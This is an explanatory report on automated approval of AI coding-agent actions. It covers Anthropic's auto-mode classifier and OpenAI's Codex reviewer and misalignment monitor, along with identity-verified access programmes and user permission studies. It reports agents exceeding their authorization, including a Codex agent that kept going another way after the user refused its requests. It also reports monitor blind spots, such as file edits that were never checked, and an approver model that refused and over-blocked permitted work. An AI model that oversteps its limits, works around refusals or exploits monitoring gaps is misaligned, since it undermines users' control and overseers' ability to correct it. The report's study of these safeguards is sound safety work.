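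Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. But the full system also missed 17% of a separate set of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because that set was so small, the true miss rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

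A wrong block usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI introduced for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than before, according to OpenAI, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. That is even higher than the approval rate among Claude Code's users, so an approval rate alone cannot show whether anyone is paying attention.

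Automatic approvers do much worse when the user's instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with a clear goal but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. The classifier never checked more than a third of all changes, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, since these tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

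Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to find out why. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Of 143 actions that exceeded the agent's authorization, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had looked up. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had each product's approver judge the same actions again.

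| Product | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold did not. When the agents themselves received the limits at the start, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own and would probably forget something.

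Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. In one run, Codex's approver rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged them reversible or small. An officer might similarly excuse a tag wearer's short unapproved stop.

### The agent's mistakes and the user's misuse

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in what it reads, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The list does not include malicious users. Someone who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network will approve every step, and auto mode's classifier relies on the user's wishes to decide what to allow. Auto mode is supposed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the user can switch to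 another mode or run the command personally.

The error rates of automatic approvers are therefore weak evidence of how well a company can detect misuse. To prevent misuse, providers block some kinds of request for everyone, then relax the blocks for people they have checked.

### Verified access for security and biology work

Anyone can use Claude to review their own code or fix known weaknesses, but its safeguards may interrupt someone analysing malware or testing whether a weakness is exploitable. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces these interruptions for security professionals. Applicants must provide details for an identity check, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to send a decision or a request for more information within seven business days.

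The programme has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic may refuse organisations that it cannot verify, whose main business is not defence, or that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw their access later.

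OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, was previously called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to use a verified person's account. The identity check includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and planned defensive work, as OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains, and approval is not automatic.

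These checks also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individual members' access because of a technical fault in verification. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff cannot override or explain a failed check. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had verified at once complained of passing the ID check but still being turned down by OpenAI, with no way to escalate.

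One complaint cannot show how common such refusals are, and Anthropic's seven-day figure is a target, not a measured average. To judge the burden, an outsider would need to know how many people apply, how many the companies refuse, and how many of those refused later succeed.

Approved users can still be blocked. OpenAI's members may still get refusals if a request looks offensive or too ambiguous, and the standard safeguards on OpenAI's Astra models still apply to those on the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. In an email to one member, Anthropic (2026) said it would continue to block ransomware development whatever a user's status, but offered a form for reporting false positives.

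A student whose virus experiment is failing would need a university to apply for OpenAI's looser limits on biology, while a freelance security researcher can apply alone.

### Stopped conversations and refused requests

OpenAI also interrupts agents that may have misunderstood their instructions. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and that can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that the system may flag legitimate activity, and that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. Like a "potential" breach of a curfew, a flag is a reason to investigate, but OpenAI can stop the work before anyone has investigated.

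Users' options after a pause depend on how they were using the model. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, someone whose chat is paused can read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and, where the option is available, let the agent continue. Users on a mobile phone, or covered by an agreement that OpenAI will not retain the customer's data, may get no detailed explanation and no way to resume. Software developers using OpenAI's programming interface generally cannot resume a stopped conversation.

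Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, it may stop a task halfway through. An agent stopped while moving a company's records to a new database could leave half of them in each place, which might be worse than letting the agent finish.

To estimate how many of its pauses are mistaken, OpenAI could count how often users read the findings and choose to continue. That estimate would be unreliable if people clicked through the findings as quickly as they click through permission prompts.

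Wrong blocks add up over a session, as wrong flags do on an account. At Gusto, a payroll software company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were useful, because wrong blocks alone could produce a similar rate. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 9.5% of entirely harmless sessions with 25 checked actions would include a block.

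Refusals can also make a safety check look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's approver with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the number of forbidden actions missed fell from ten to one out of 24. But the stronger model answered none of the 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal to answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

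There is less evidence about biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models screened proteins for danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on 100 harmless proteins, Claude Opus 4.8 on only 82 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 63. The missing verdicts include technical errors as well as refusals, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. None of the three models wrongly flagged more than one harmless protein, but that count leaves out the missing verdicts, which are no more useful to a biologist than a false flag.

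### Approving each action or a whole class

Requiring approval for each action lets the user object when an agent changes course. This matters because an agent may try another approach after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

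Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the approaches by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group was asked to approve every action, another saw only those that a model referred to them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

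| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. This is not strong evidence against deciding in advance, because most participants did not do so. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Rules set to "allow" or "never" blocked 31 of 46 unrequested actions (67%), though people who choose firm rules may differ from those who don't.

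Participants in Yan's study who had to review every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts should have been refused. People probably stay attentive longer under those conditions than when one command in hundreds is dangerous.

Approving a whole class of actions means fewer prompts for the user, but the class can be too broad. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue while silently widening what the agent can do. Users can instead approve a plan and let software check each action against it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to give plans more thought. A plan also gives the software definite limits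 to enforce, like those that Yang and colleagues added.

A plan written by the user offers no protection against a user who intends harm, so the provider has to decide whom to trust. Approving people once spares honest professionals from justifying every request. Suppose 100,000 people want help testing software for weaknesses, and 100 of them are criminals. If an identity check admits 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the criminals, it gives easier access to 94,905 honest people and 10 criminals, and turns away 4,995 honest people.

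About one in 9,500 of the people it admits is a criminal, down from one in 1,000. The provider has good reason to interrupt these members less often, since an even larger share of its flags on them would be wrong. But the ten criminals among them would also face fewer blocks, and the provider cannot tell from a name and a job what someone will do next month. OpenAI states in the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse and uses them together with its other safeguards.
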